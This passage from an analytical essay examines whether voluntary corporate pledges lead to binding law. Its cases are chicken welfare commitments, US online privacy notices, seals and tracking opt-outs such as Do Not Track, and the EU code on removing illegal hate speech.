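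Even if a company had an independent 80% chance of meeting each of the five requirements, it would have only a 33% chance of meeting all five. In practice, most of the difficulty comes from the breed requirement. Many British companies have given chickens more space and better conditions while resisting slower-growing birds. KFC had promised to use only slower-growing birds, but its 2024 report put them at 1% of its chickens in Western Europe and 0.7% in Britain and Ireland, according to Wicked Leeks' *KFC's Better Chicken Commitment bites the dust*. KFC did not mention them in its next report. A narrower pledge might have done fairly well if it had left out breed, but it might have failed just as badly if it had covered only breed.

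The later start probably matters too, especially outside Europe. Leading American restaurants and convenience stores that kept their cage-free egg pledges took an average of 6.57 years to do so, and companies gave themselves between three and seven years for the chicken commitment. A few more years would help a company that was halfway there, but would do little for one that had reached 1% and stopped reporting.

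On 19 February 2026, eight restaurant groups, whose eighteen British brands include KFC, Nando's and Burger King, gave up their pledge on slower-growing chicken, The Caterer reported. They argued that these birds need larger farms and cause more greenhouse gas emissions, and that chicken was already in short supply. They formed their own Sustainable Chicken Forum, much as some forestry companies had set up easier certification schemes. Footprint reports that slow progress on breeds was a key driver of the split. Leaving together made it harder for campaigners to single out one company. Campaigners had praised Nando's the year before for its record on cage-free eggs, so a company can keep a narrow promise while abandoning a broader one.

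McDonald's refused the broader Better Chicken Commitment in 2017 and never signed it. Instead, it set eight chicken welfare commitments of its own that year, due by the end of 2024. They included a change in slaughter method that campaigners also wanted, and a plan to measure how birds fared on farms. By the end of 2023 the company had data on 6.8 billion birds, but it did not publish its welfare targets, and its commitments did not cover breed. The commitments count as some growth in scope after the egg pledge, but outsiders could hardly check whether the company met them. New Food reports that a 2025 ranking of fast-food companies in seven European countries criticised McDonald's and KFC for failing to make meaningful improvements for chickens.

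Dutch experience suggests that slower-growing chickens are commercially viable when a whole market switches to them. Faunalytics says the entire Dutch chicken industry has met the Beter Leven ("Better Life") standard, which is stricter than the Better Chicken Commitment, and attributes this to cooperation along the supply chain. "Entire" is probably too strong, because Faunalytics also compares Dutch prices for slower-growing and conventional chicken, which implies that conventional chicken is still sold, and one of its references covers only supermarkets. Even so, if all the main supermarkets switch together, none has to worry about a rival selling cheaper chicken. In Britain, restaurant groups cooperated just as closely to leave the Better Chicken Commitment.

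### From pledges to laws

Eleven American states had restricted cages for hens by 2026, and ten of them had banned their use on farms in the state, according to The Humane League. Some also restrict sales, which matters more to a supermarket chain because sales restrictions apply to eggs from anywhere. California voters approved a measure against cramped cages in 2008, years before most companies had made any pledge, and a stricter one in 2018. Massachusetts voters passed theirs in November 2016, soon after the main wave of pledges, and most of the other states followed.

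This order fits a ratchet from pledge to law, but California voters didn't need a wave of pledges to pass their first measure, which is a reason not to read too much into the order. Animal groups used undercover investigations, lawsuits and ballot measures alongside their corporate campaigns, so the same pressure could have produced both the pledges and the later laws.

Pledges may have helped the state bans on caged eggs by giving farmers a stake in them. A farmer who has paid for cage-free barns can lose sales to cheaper caged eggs unless a law bans their sale. The Humane League says egg producers now support the bans, though it campaigns for them and so has an interest in saying this. If it is right, this resembles DuPont's interest in a stricter treaty on CFCs, except that the support comes from the pledging companies' suppliers rather than the companies themselves.

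Laws can also make pledges harder to keep for a time. Food Processing reported in 2022 that rules in California and elsewhere had sharply increased demand for cage-free eggs, which raised prices and made the eggs hard to find. Eggs sent to California to meet the legal requirement aren't available to a shop in Texas that has only pledged to sell cage-free. Once farms have expanded, the effect should reverse, because the laws guarantee them a market.

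The laws are not secure either. In 2023 the Supreme Court rejected a challenge by pork producers to California's 2018 measure, which also covers pigs. But Bollard and Buckland report that in the first half of 2025, when egg prices were high, Nevada's governor suspended a ban for 120 days and Arizona's governor delayed one by seven years. Agriculture Secretary Brooke Rollins was pressing Congress to override every state ban on selling eggs from caged hens. If she succeeded, companies in those states could sell them again, and whether they did would show how much of their progress came from the pledges.

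Europe has had a similar delay. The European Commission promised that by 2023 it would propose an end to cages across the European Union, but it missed that deadline and was still asking for evidence in June 2025.

### How much to ask for

Campaigners disagree about how much to demand at once. *Corporate Campaigns* describes a trade-off in which each added requirement could help animals more but also raises the company's costs and makes the demand harder to explain. Companies respond better to requests that the public understands and accepts. A certification label may avoid this problem, because shoppers can recognise the label without knowing every rule behind it. Timing also matters, since a campaign against killing male chicks would have been futile ten years earlier, when no company could yet buy a working alternative.

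A demand can also be too small. By 2012 the Humane Society of the United States had given up hope of a cage-free industry and was backing a federal bill that would have moved hens into larger "enriched" cages, with additions such as a perch and a nest box. The pork industry, which opposed any federal law on farm animal welfare, defeated the bill. Within four years many of the largest American food companies had promised to eliminate cages. If the bill had passed, farmers would have spent heavily on new cages and would have had good reason to resist replacing them.

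Canada's experience supports this worry. Its egg industry largely chose enriched cages, which give each hen only about 20% more space, and 18% of Canadian hens are cage-free, compared with 46% in the United States. But the European Union, which banned older cages in 2012, still allows enriched ones, and 62% of its hens are now cage-free, up from 44% a decade ago. A modest reform seems to have slowed the next one in Canada but not in Europe, where retailers in several large countries later stopped selling caged eggs.

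Advocates disagree about a similar choice involving McDonald's. Some think the movement was too quick to dismiss the company's chicken commitments as "humanewashing", and would rather work with the industry on its own welfare measures and press it to set public targets. Others reply that McDonald's mostly promised what the industry was already doing, and that groups in several countries had tried to work with it and failed. They consider the Better Chicken Commitment's breed requirement essential, because more space does little for a bird whose legs can't support its weight. Dropping that requirement would almost certainly raise the fulfilment rate, but it would also remove the change that companies most want to avoid.

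Some advocates reject the egg pledges too. United Poultry Concerns' *Cage-Free Commitment* describes the new promise by Hannaford, one of Ahold Delhaize's chains, as a sentence for the hens, not a victory. Bollard and Buckland think the evidence that hens suffer less outside cages is overwhelming. They also cite the activist Wayne Hsiung, who at first opposed the cage-free campaigns but has since called them probably the most successful in the history of animal rights, at least for their influence on the industry.

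## The history of online privacy pledges

Companies began making promises about personal data in the 1990s, so these promises have a longer record than most cage-free egg pledges. An American company that breaks one can face a federal case as well as the bad publicity that a food company risks by missing its cage-free deadline. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the country's consumer protection agency, can treat the broken promise as a deception.

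### Privacy notices

In the mid-1990s few American laws limited what a website could do with its visitors' data. The industry favoured "notice and choice", in which a site published a policy on its use of data and visitors could opt out of some uses. Solove and Hartzog, in *The FTC and the New Common Law of Privacy* (2014), describe these policies as partly an attempt to convince lawmakers that further regulation was unnecessary.

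In March 1998 the FTC examined more than 1,400 websites. Of the 674 in its general sample of American commercial sites, 92% collected personal information, but only 14% disclosed anything about their practices. The agency asked Congress for a law on children's data, and Congress passed one the same year. The FTC gave the industry more time on adults' data, and a majority of commissioners did so again in *Self-Regulation and Privacy Online* (1999).

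Notices then spread quickly. The FTC's *Privacy Online* (2000) compares the agency's own surveys with others from 1999:

| Share of websites | 1998 | 1999 | 2000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broad sample, any privacy disclosure | 14% | 66% | 88% |
| Most popular sites, any privacy disclosure | 71% | 93% | 100% |
| Broad sample, a full privacy policy | 2% | 44% | 62% |

The broad samples exaggerate the change, because the 1998 sample represented commercial sites of all sizes and the later ones included only sites with heavy traffic. The popular sites are easier to compare, and most of them already disclosed something in 1998. The standard for disclosure was also low, since a site got credit for merely stating that its order form was secure.

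For the 2000 survey, FTC staff also read the notices and compared them with four long-established principles. A site should tell people what it collects, give them a choice about further uses, let them see and correct their data, and keep the data secure. Among sites that collected personal information, only 20% of the broad sample and 42% of the most popular group addressed all four, even in part. Many more sites made privacy promises than two years earlier, but the standards they promised to meet were still low.

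In May 2000 the FTC voted 3–2 to ask Congress for a law requiring all four practices. *Dissenting Statement of Commissioner Orson Swindle* called the FTC's report "embarrassingly flawed" and the agency's change of position on self-regulation unwarranted.

The agency backed away from new privacy legislation in October 2001 under a new chairman. Muris (2001), in *Remarks at The Privacy 2001 Conference*, called for "more law enforcement, not more laws". A 1999 law had already made banks send out privacy notices, and he thought hardly anyone could understand the mass of paper that resulted. He also objected that a law for websites would ignore data collected offline, and that nobody had good figures on its costs and benefits. He promised to increase the agency's privacy resources by half and proposed a national do-not-call list for telemarketing.

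Muris called the industry's response impressive, noting that only 2% of all sites had privacy notices in 1998 and virtually all of the most popular sites did by 2000, but these figures cover different groups of sites. Anthony (2001) replied in *Statement of Commissioner Sheila Anthony on the Commissions Privacy Agenda* that the private sector as a whole was still failing to regulate itself. The spread of notices gave Muris an argument against a privacy law, but he had arrived with a new administration and might have opposed one anyway.

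### How breaking a promise became illegal

Early attempts by customers to enforce privacy policies as contracts included several lawsuits against airlines that had shared passenger records with the government after the attacks of September 2001. According to Solove and Hartzog, these claims failed mainly because the passengers couldn't show they had suffered a loss. One court also doubted that a broad statement of company policy was a contract at all.

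The FTC could challenge a broken privacy pledge without proving a contract, because its founding statute forbids deceptive practices in commerce. A company that publishes one policy and follows another may be misleading its customers. In early cases the agency accused GeoCities, a web-hosting company, of misrepresenting why it collected personal information, and the retailer Toysmart of falsely promising never to share customers' data. Almost all such cases end in a settlement. The resulting order may require the company to set up a privacy programme, keep records and submit to outside assessments, and the company can be fined for breaking the order.

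Google's experience shows how a voluntary statement can become costly. In 2011 it settled FTC charges that it had broken its privacy promises when it launched its social network Buzz, and agreed to an order barring further misrepresentations. The next year the FTC accused it of placing tracking cookies in Apple's Safari browser after telling users that Safari's settings would block them. Google paid $22.5 million for violating the order.

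In its 2000 report, the FTC acknowledged that it generally had no authority to make a company adopt a privacy policy, so a company could avoid breaking a promise by promising little or nothing. Food companies probably prefer vague statements about animal welfare for the same reason. Solove and Hartzog argue that the FTC gradually went beyond enforcing promises, treating some practices as unfair whatever the company's policy and developing its settlements into something like a body of law.

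Legislators later made privacy notices compulsory for some companies. The 1999 banking law was an early example, and California later required commercial sites that collected its residents' personal information to post a policy. Privacy notices therefore count as a ratchet. Companies started publishing them voluntarily, the FTC began punishing false ones, and in many cases the law then required them. The duties became broader and more binding, but their demands on companies increased much less. A site could comply with a notice-only law by disclosing that it sold everything it collected.

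### Privacy seals

Few visitors would read a privacy policy, so some organisations offered websites a seal to show that someone had checked it. The best-known of these organisations was TRUSTe, a non-profit that large internet companies helped to found. America Online's policy carried the TRUSTe seal in 1999. The seal certified that a site would tell users what information it gathered, how it used that information and with whom it shared it, but this promise did not limit how the site could use the information.

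The FTC had hoped that privacy seal programmes would enforce the industry's promises. By 2000 one of them, TRUSTe, had licensed more than 1,200 sites, but only 8% of the sites in the FTC's broad sample displayed a seal from any programme.

Edelman (2009), in *Adverse Selection in Online "Trust" Certifications*, tested whether websites with a trust seal were safer than those without one. They should be if the certifier checks applicants carefully. But dubious sites gain the most from looking respectable, so they have the most reason to apply when the checks are careless. Edelman used data from SiteAdvisor, a company whose software signed up to websites with new email addresses, counted the resulting junk mail, and installed the programs that sites offered to see whether they were harmful.

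Of 924 sites with TRUSTe's seal, SiteAdvisor rated 50 (5.4%) untrustworthy, compared with 2.5% of more than half a million sites without the seal. The difference remained when Edelman controlled for a site's popularity and type, and when he looked only at sites that offered downloads or email sign-ups.

The quality of TRUSTe's membership also seems to have fallen. None of its 28 members in January 1998 was untrustworthy by SiteAdvisor's later ratings, but 3.4% of its 1,554 members in January 2006 were. (This is below 5.4% because the main comparison covered only the more popular sites.) The electricity companies that joined Climate Challenge late similarly benefited from the programme's reputation without making much effort. But Edelman had no record of how sites behaved in earlier years, so he had to assume each had always behaved as it did when SiteAdvisor tested it.

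The ratings also used different criteria from TRUSTe's rules. A site could send hundreds of emails a week, which SiteAdvisor would mark down, without breaking any promise in its privacy policy. Edelman, who sat on SiteAdvisor's advisory board, argued that users cared about such behaviour and took the seal as a sign of good conduct in general. TRUSTe (2006) rejected an earlier version of his findings, responding that 12% of applicants failed to earn certification and that every certified site had to change something before it was certified.

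Even if both figures are right, they describe initial checks. Edelman found that TRUSTe had received 3,416 complaints since January 2003 and had concluded that none required a member to change its practices. It had reportedly revoked two certifications in ten years. Members paid TRUSTe up to $7,999 a year, so it lost revenue whenever it refused an applicant or expelled a member.

In November 2014 the FTC announced a settlement with TRUSTe. The agency alleged that between 2006 and January 2013 the company had skipped more than 1,000 of the annual reviews it advertised. Privacy Laws & Business' *TRUSTe settles charges with US FTC* (2014) reports the chief executive's reply that these were fewer than 10% of all annual reviews, and that most of the clients affected had two-year contracts and were reviewed every other year. TRUSTe paid $200,000, or less than $200 for each missed review. The final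 order, which the FTC (2015) approved the following March, barred the company from misrepresenting its certification process.

TRUSTe's privacy seal fairly clearly helped shield companies from scrutiny and regulation. TRUSTe's checks on its members were weak, but the seal helped them look trustworthy, and in 1999 the FTC cited such programmes when it advised against a general privacy law.

The Better Business Bureau's stricter privacy seal did better but stayed small. Only 3 of 287 sites with the seal failed SiteAdvisor's tests, but the sample was too small to show that the seal made a real difference. The bureau examined applicants in more detail, which slowed approvals, and it later closed the programme to new applicants. Environmental programmes with demanding entry conditions also tended to attract few members.

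### The advertisers' opt-out

A privacy policy covers the site a person chooses to visit, but advertising networks follow people across many sites. The FTC gave the example of a man who looks at golf bags on one site, searches for Hawaii on another, and a week later sees an advertisement for golf holidays in Hawaii on a news site. One advertising network serves all three sites and recognises him from a cookie, a small file it has stored in his browser. In *Online Profiling*, its 2000 report to Congress on the practice, the FTC acknowledged "real challenges" in creating effective self-regulation for this industry.

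The FTC invited the networks to discuss the problem in 1999, and nine of them signed a set of principles in July 2000 as the Network Advertising Initiative (NAI). According to Dixon's *The Network Advertising Initiative* (2007), members promised not to target advertising using sensitive data that identified a person, and to get people's consent before linking their names to browsing records the networks had already collected anonymously. Anonymous tracking would continue unless a person opted out.

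The FTC praised the Network Advertising Initiative's (NAI) principles but still asked Congress for a law. The founding companies accounted for more than 90% of the industry by revenue, but the agency pointed out that a voluntary code could not bind the rest, or companies that later left. Congress didn't act, and by 2002 the NAI had two members. Dixon argues that companies lost interest once the pressure was gone. The dot-com crash also contributed, since several founding companies closed or changed owners around that time.

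The opt-out worked badly. To stop a network tracking them, people had to accept a special cookie from it, and they lost that protection whenever they cleared their cookies. Dixon's organisation, the World Privacy Forum, tried the NAI's opt-out page on various computers and found that it failed more than half the time on some ordinary set-ups. The NAI reported about a million visits to the page in 2006, but did not report how many visitors had successfully opted out.

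The principles did not change for eight years, although the technology did. CDT (2008), a digital rights group, found companies using "Flash cookies", which the usual browser controls didn't remove, to track people who had chosen not to be tracked. The principles also let members use health information for advertising as long as it did not identify anyone.

The NAI revised its code in 2008 and several times afterwards. The revisions added limits on advertising to children, required consent for some health data and for precise location, and extended the rules to mobile apps and to advertising based on email lists. Membership recovered, reaching 100 companies in 2016. But the basic arrangement of 2000 survived every revision. Members could still track people by default, and could still collect some data about people who opted out of targeted advertising.

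Other advertising groups published similar principles in 2009 and formed the Digital Advertising Alliance to run them. Advertisers had to mark targeted advertisements with a link to more information and a way to opt out, which was more than the principles from 2000 had required. *AdChoices Compliance with Online Behavioral Advertising Notice and Choice Requirements* (2011) found that most members met some of the industry's requirements, but it also found numerous failures to comply, usually because the link was missing.

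The NAI weakened its code as privacy law became stronger. In July 2023 it paused enforcement to write new rules that reflected state privacy laws. It then replaced the code with a "framework" of binding but general principles and non-binding advice (NAI, 2024). Members must disclose how they handle data, follow the law and have procedures to check that they do, according to MediaPost's *NAI Scraps Privacy Code, Offers Framework Instead*. "We didn't want to be a 51st state law," the NAI's president, Leigh Freund, told MediaPost. When the NAI announced the change, she said the aim was to help companies understand their legal duties "rather than impose additional restrictions".

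The NAI ended its opt-out tools on 15 September 2025. *Loeb & Loeb's The NAI Sunsets Its Legacy Opt-Out Tools (2025)* warns companies that links to them in privacy policies no longer work. The NAI now directs people to the Digital Advertising Alliance's tools. It still checks its members, and NAI (2026) reports more than 70 reviews in the first round under the framework.

Freund's reasoning makes sense for a company that must already satisfy a dozen or more state laws. But a person in a state without a privacy law has lost the code's specific limits without gaining any legal ones. The opt-out pledge is best described as a ceiling on what its members would commit to. For years they extended it to more types of data and devices but kept tracking people by default. They then withdrew those extensions, which a ratchet would have made difficult.

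### Do Not Track

Privacy groups wanted a single setting that would work everywhere, and in 2007 they proposed a register like the one for unwanted telephone calls. Researchers later found a simpler method. Whenever a browser requests a page, it sends a few lines of technical information. Do Not Track added a line to signal to the site and any advertising networks on it that the user did not want to be tracked. Firefox introduced the setting in 2011, and the other main browsers followed. The signal could not block tracking, so it worked only if companies chose to obey it.

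On 23 February 2012 the Digital Advertising Alliance promised at a White House event that its members would honour a browser signal by the end of the year. The members, including Google, Microsoft and Yahoo, delivered nearly 90% of targeted online advertising in the United States. The promise fits the definition of a first commitment well because it specified an action and a date and was made in public. Congress was considering Do Not Track bills at the time, but none passed.

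The companies had not agreed with privacy groups on what "track" meant. In guidance from February 2009, the FTC had defined behavioural advertising as tracking a person's activities over time to deliver targeted advertisements, according to a comparison of industry codes by CDT (2009). That definition covers both collecting information about a person and using it. Suppose a woman turns on the signal and reads about diabetes on a news site. Advertisers thought an advertising network should stop using that visit to choose her advertisements, but could still record it for purposes such as market research. Privacy groups thought the network should not keep any record of her visits.

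The World Wide Web Consortium, which sets technical standards for the web, had formed a group in 2011 to settle such questions. Its task became harder in mid-2012, when Microsoft announced that the next version of Internet Explorer would send the signal unless users turned it off. The advertisers had promised to honour only a choice that users made themselves, and in October the alliance announced that members could ignore Microsoft's default setting. The requirement that users make the choice themselves thus worked as an escape clause. It was reasonable in that a default doesn't show what a user wants, although tracking was also a default that users hadn't chosen.

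The alliance left the standards group in September 2013. Yahoo stopped honouring the signal in 2014, and most advertising companies had never honoured it. California passed a law in 2013 that required websites to disclose how they responded to the signal, but they could comply by stating that they ignored it. The standards group closed in January 2019 because too few companies had adopted its work. Apple removed the setting from Safari soon afterwards, partly because trackers could use the signal to tell one browser from another.

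Judging by the record up to 2019, the Do Not Track promise gave the industry cover. The industry gained a White House event and time, while companies still tracked most people who turned on the signal.

### A similar signal with a law behind it

In 2018 California passed a privacy law that gave people the right to tell a business not to sell their data. State regulations that took effect in August 2020 required businesses to accept that opt-out from a browser setting. Two months later a group of researchers, publishers and browser makers launched Global Privacy Control, which adds a line to each web request. It works much as Do Not Track did, but a business covered by the California law can be fined for ignoring the new signal.

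California's attorney general brought the first major case, against the cosmetics retailer Sephora, which paid $1.2 million in August 2022 to settle allegations that it had sold customers' data without telling them and ignored their opt-out signals. In July 2025 the health website Healthline paid $1.55 million over claims that it kept sharing data with advertisers after readers had opted out. That September California's privacy agency fined the retailer Tractor Supply $1.35 million, partly for failing to honour opt-out signals. Colorado, Connecticut and several other states now also require businesses to honour them. These sums are small for large companies, but nobody had been fined merely for ignoring Do Not Track.

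Most people still couldn't send the Global Privacy Control signal without installing extra software, because Chrome, Safari and Microsoft's Edge did not offer it. In 2024 California Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed a bill that would have required browsers and mobile operating systems to include the setting. In October 2025 he signed one that covers only browsers and takes effect on 1 January 2027. By the time he signed it, even part of the advertising industry was distributing the signal. Loeb & Loeb report that the NAI released its own Global Privacy Control extension when it shut down its old opt-out tools.

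The new signal is more binding than Do Not Track but narrower. People use it to tell a business not to sell their data or share it for advertising across sites, but it does not stop a site from recording what they do there. Kirkebø and Langford found the same trade-off in human rights standards, which were rarely both broad and strongly enforced.

The promise that companies made about Do Not Track in 2012 contributed very little to the later rules for browsers, which drew partly on the technical idea. The companies had dropped the promise years before browsers faced a legal duty. Someone who judged Do Not Track in 2027 instead of 2019 might still call it a ratchet, because by then a voluntary signal will have led to that duty.

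### Google and third-party cookies

The largest of these promises came from Google, which announced in January 2020 that it intended to remove support for third-party cookies from Chrome within two years. These cookies come from a company other than the site a person is visiting, and they let an advertising network recognise the same browser on many sites. Chrome handles about two-thirds of the world's web browsing. Safari and Firefox were already blocking many third-party cookies, but Apple and Mozilla, unlike Google, did not earn most of their money from advertising.

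Google promised to act only once it had developed replacements that met the needs of users, publishers and advertisers. Google, which sold advertising, would therefore help decide whether advertisers' needs had been met. Walmart's cage-free goal similarly depended on prices and supplies that Walmart could influence.

| Date | Google's plan for third-party cookies |
|---|---|
| January 2020 | Remove them within two years |
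| June 2021 | Remove them by late 2023 |
| July 2022 | Start removing them in the second half of 2024 |
| April 2024 | Start removing them in early 2025 |
| July 2024 | Keep them, and ask users to choose |
| April 2025 | Keep them, with no new question to users |

Britain's Competition and Markets Authority was also partly responsible for the delays. It began investigating in January 2021 because removing the cookies could hurt rival advertising companies that depended on them, while Google would still have data from its search engine, YouTube and users' accounts. In February 2022 the regulator accepted legally binding commitments from Google. Google agreed to design the replacements under the regulator's supervision and to keep the cookies until the regulator's competition concerns were resolved.

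Part of Google's voluntary privacy plan became binding, but that part protected competitors. The regulator could stop Google from removing the cookies too soon but could not make it remove them. Once Google abandoned the plan, the commitments were no longer needed, and the regulator released Google from them in October 2025. The same day, Google announced that it would retire most of the replacement technologies it had spent six years developing.

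In January 2024 Google restricted third-party cookies for 1% of Chrome users, but the removal went no further. At the start of 2026, Chrome still allowed the cookies by default, although users could block them in the settings. Judged by Google's conduct, the pledge was cover, but that word may suggest more calculation than there was. Advertisers and regulators both objected to Google's replacements for the cookies, and Google spent heavily on them when it could have gotten good publicity for less money.

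The case also raises a problem with relying on one powerful company to act first. Chrome's size made the promise valuable, because a single decision could have changed tracking on most of the web. That size also gave competitors a strong reason to object and a regulator a good reason to listen to them. A smaller browser could block the cookies without anyone's permission but would protect far fewer people.

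### Whether the pledges led to the laws

The main argument that the pledges worked is based on the content of later laws. The 1999 banking law required notices like those websites had already begun to publish voluntarily. California's 2018 law lets people opt out of the sale of their data, much as the advertisers' code let them opt out of targeting. Global Privacy Control reuses the design of Do Not Track. By the time legislators acted, companies had been writing policies and processing opt-outs for years, so legislators could see that both were feasible. DuPont's early promise on CFCs may have had a similar effect on governments.

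The opposing case is that legislators acted because the pledges had failed. The FTC gave this reason in 2000, concluding that industry efforts alone were not enough. California gave browser signals legal force only after companies had ignored them for years. The 1998 children's privacy law followed a survey that found parents had very little control over data collection.

But failed pledges did not reliably lead to a law. In the same 1998 survey, 54% of children's sites disclosed something about their practices, compared with 14% of all commercial sites. Congress protected only children, even though the record was much worse for adults by that measure. Children's political appeal seems to have mattered more than how badly the pledges had failed.

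The pledges may also have held laws back. Solove and Hartzog cite research that attributes the jump in privacy notices to the FTC's threat to recommend legislation, as models of pre-emption predict. The Center for Digital Democracy, which campaigns for privacy laws, blames Congress's failure to act mainly on the industry's claims about self-regulation. In 2009 there were no federal regulations specific to behavioural advertising, and the Congressional Research Service (2009) reported that the FTC preferred self-regulation to government intervention. A quarter of a century after the FTC's request, Congress had still not passed a general privacy law. Business lobbying and disagreements between the parties could explain much of that delay even without the pledges.

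California's law came about because Alastair Mactaggart, a San Francisco property developer, paid for a campaign. He spent about $3 million on a ballot measure and collected more than 600,000 signatures. The measure then became more popular because of news that Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, had obtained data on millions of Facebook users. Legislators passed their own version in June 2018, within days of the deadline for Mactaggart to withdraw his. In the pre-emption models, the cost of organising helps to prevent a law. Mactaggart could afford a campaign that most campaigners could not, and none of the industry's pledges was generous enough to dissuade him.

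The delay helped the industry. American internet advertising brought in $4.6 billion in 1999 and more than $100 billion in 2018. Most of that growth would probably have happened even under a privacy law, but by 2018 legislators were regulating a large, established business that depended on tracking. The state laws that followed mostly let companies use ordinary personal data for advertising until the person objects, as the NAI's members had proposed in 2000. Even California's browser law only requires browsers to offer an opt-out signal, which users will still have to turn on.

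## The history of content moderation codes

American companies wrote most of their own privacy promises, and a regulator could punish them for false ones. For hate speech and disinformation, the European Commission, the executive of the European Union (EU), helped arrange the promises and then published tests of whether companies kept the first one. These tests measured one narrow commitment over almost a decade, and the privacy record has no comparable series.

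### A promise to review reports within a day

On 31 May 2016 Facebook, Microsoft, Twitter and YouTube promised to review most valid reports of illegal hate speech in less than 24 hours and to remove the content "if necessary". EU ministers had asked for a code after the terrorist attacks in Brussels that March. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on Countering Illegal Hate Speech Online* relies on a 2008 EU law that defines such speech as public incitement to violence or hatred against people because of their race, colour, religion, descent, or national or ethnic origin. This speech was already illegal, so the companies were mainly promising to deal with it faster.

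The promise was easier to keep than it sounds. A company that received 1,000 valid reports could keep it by reviewing 501 within a day, even if it left the other 499 for a month. It could also keep it by quickly rejecting every report, because the deadline applied only to the review. The companies also agreed to check reports against their own rules first, and to turn to national law only "where necessary".

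Civil society groups and a few public bodies sent the test reports, usually over about six weeks. They first reported a post as ordinary users. If the company ignored them, they reported it again through a channel reserved for trusted organisations (Michalon, 2025, *The role of civil society organisations in co-regulating online hate speech*). The Commission compiled the results.

| Results published | Reports reviewed within 24 hours | Reported content removed |
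|---|---|---|
| December 2016 | 40% | 28% |
| May 2017 | 51% | 59% |
| January 2018 | 82% | 70% |
| February 2019 | 89% | 72% |
| June 2020 | 90% | 71% |
| October 2021 | 81% | 63% |
| November 2022 | 64% | 64% |
| April 2026 (revised code, new method) | 58% | 61% |

The companies missed their target in the first round. The European Commission's *Code of Conduct on countering illegal hate speech online* (2016) gives results for 600 reports from 12 organisations. YouTube reviewed 61% of the reports it received within a day, Facebook 50% and Twitter 24%. The signatories removed about 30% of the content reported to them. The rate for all 600 reports was slightly lower because it included 44 sent to companies that hadn't signed the code.

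Speed improved most between the second and third rounds, when Germany was also changing its law. The German government had obtained a similar promise from Facebook, Twitter and YouTube before the EU did, and it paid a youth-protection group, jugendschutz.net, to test whether they kept it. In early 2017 the group found that YouTube deleted 90% of the illegal posts that ordinary users reported, Facebook 39% and Twitter 1%. That June the German parliament passed a law that required large social networks to delete obviously illegal posts within 24 hours and allowed fines of up to €50 million. A company that hired moderators to comply with the German law would also have done better in the EU's tests, so we can't attribute all of the improvement to the code.

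By the test that ended in May 2022, the overall share of reports reviewed within a day had fallen 26 percentage points from its peak, but the companies were still keeping their promise to review a majority in that time. The European Commission's *Countering illegal hate speech online* (2022) gives the figures as 92% for TikTok, 83% for YouTube, 64% for Facebook, 57% for Instagram and 54% for Twitter. Elon Musk's takeover can't explain Twitter's result, because he didn't buy the company until that October.

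Pre-emption theory is one explanation. The Commission proposed a binding law, the Digital Services Act, in December 2020, and negotiators agreed on it in April 2022, during the seventh round. Results improved while good conduct might still have made a law seem unnecessary, then got worse once a law was coming. But TikTok's results improved in 2022, which doesn't fit this explanation. The pandemic had also disrupted moderators' work everywhere, and the groups sending the reports changed from round to round.

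### What the tests could not show

The companies knew roughly when the tests would take place. The Commission told them the general period, and several of the groups thought that a sudden burst of reports revealed the exact timing. One participant told Michalon that nobody in the relevant departments took sick leave or holidays during the tests. A Commission official accepted that the companies probably knew about the tests but doubted that this changed how they handled hate speech.

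Some of the groups ran their own tests at other times, with EU funding. With few exceptions, companies removed a larger share of reported posts within 24 hours during the official rounds than during these tests. In 2023 the International Network Against Cyber Hate (INACH) and 21 other groups began testing continuously, so that companies could not prepare. Over the next two years most of the companies fell well short of their commitments. The groups made between 1,700 and 7,200 reports for each platform, while no company received more than 1,558 in the official 2022 round. The groups want companies to remove more hate speech, but they sent the reports in the official rounds too, so their views can't easily explain the difference in results.

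Averages also hid large differences between countries. In one unofficial test, companies assessed 98% of the reports from Estonia and Slovakia but only 2% of those from Romania.

Ordinary users probably fared worse than the published figures suggest. In 2022 companies removed content reported through the trusted channels 25 percentage points more often than content reported through the ordinary ones, even though the groups often used the trusted channels to resubmit posts that a company had already left online, which should have been the harder cases.

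The most serious flaw was that the tests could not show how often companies deleted lawful posts, because the groups reported only posts they considered illegal. Suppose two companies each receive complaints about 600 illegal posts and 400 lawful ones. The first deletes everything and scores 100% on the illegal posts. The second examines each complaint carefully, deletes 540 illegal posts and 10 lawful ones, and scores 90%. The test would rank the first company higher, although it had deleted 390 more lawful posts.

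The groups' judgments were also open to dispute. In 2022 Facebook disagreed with 15.5% of the reports it received and YouTube with 3%. Nobody asked a court to decide who was right, so the correct removal rate may have been below 100%.

### The revised hate speech code

The Digital Services Act came into force in November 2022. It requires every platform to let users report illegal content and to deal with those reports promptly, and it places extra duties on services with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. Some of the promises in the 2016 code inspired duties in the Act, which mentions the code by name.

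According to the European Commission's *The EU Code of conduct on countering illegal hate speech online*, eight more services had joined the code by then, including TikTok in 2020 and LinkedIn in 2021. On 20 January 2025 the Commission and a board of national regulators endorsed a revised version as a code of conduct under the Act. This made the code an example of *co-regulation*, in which industry writes or signs a code and a public authority supervises it under a law.

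The code now covers more companies and has more force behind it, but its central standard has hardly changed. The European Commission's *First results published under the revised Code of Conduct* (2026) gives the minimum as reviewing half of reports within 24 hours, which is what "the majority" meant in 2016. This minimum applies to reports from the monitoring groups, while the original promise covered valid reports from anyone.

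The first test under the revised code ran for six weeks in late 2025. Digital Policy Alert's *European Commission published Tiktok's assessment under code of conduct* reports that 41 organisations sent 3,356 reports. The Commission concluded that the platforms had kept their commitment but warned against comparing the results with earlier rounds because the method had changed so much.

INACH (2026), which coordinated the test, published figures that are hard to reconcile with the Commission's conclusion. It found that YouTube assessed only 20% of reports within a day, compared with 82% for Instagram, 77% for TikTok, 72% for Facebook and 55% for X (formerly Twitter). However, INACH could count a report as assessed only if the platform replied, and YouTube did not reply to 74% of reports. It may have read many of those without answering. The companies also said that a significant share of the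 cases were errors, often because the groups had used the wrong reporting channel, and all except X disputed many of the cases.

YouTube's removal rate was 90% in the official 2022 round and 27% for ordinary users' reports in INACH's 2025 figures. The change in method probably explains much of the fall, since even a sharp change in YouTube's conduct would hardly explain all of it. Platforms also used measures short of deletion more often. X, for example, often hid a post only in the country where someone had reported it.

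A platform can also review reports quickly but remove little of the content. INACH's *digiQ’s 2025 Annual Hate Speech Monitoring report* describes tests by the Slovak group digiQ in which TikTok took a median of half an hour to assess a report but left nearly 80% of the content online. Facebook took a median of 41 days to assess reports that ordinary users made through the legal channel. TikTok would easily meet the 2016 promise on review times, which Facebook would miss by a wide margin.

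### The disinformation code and its critics

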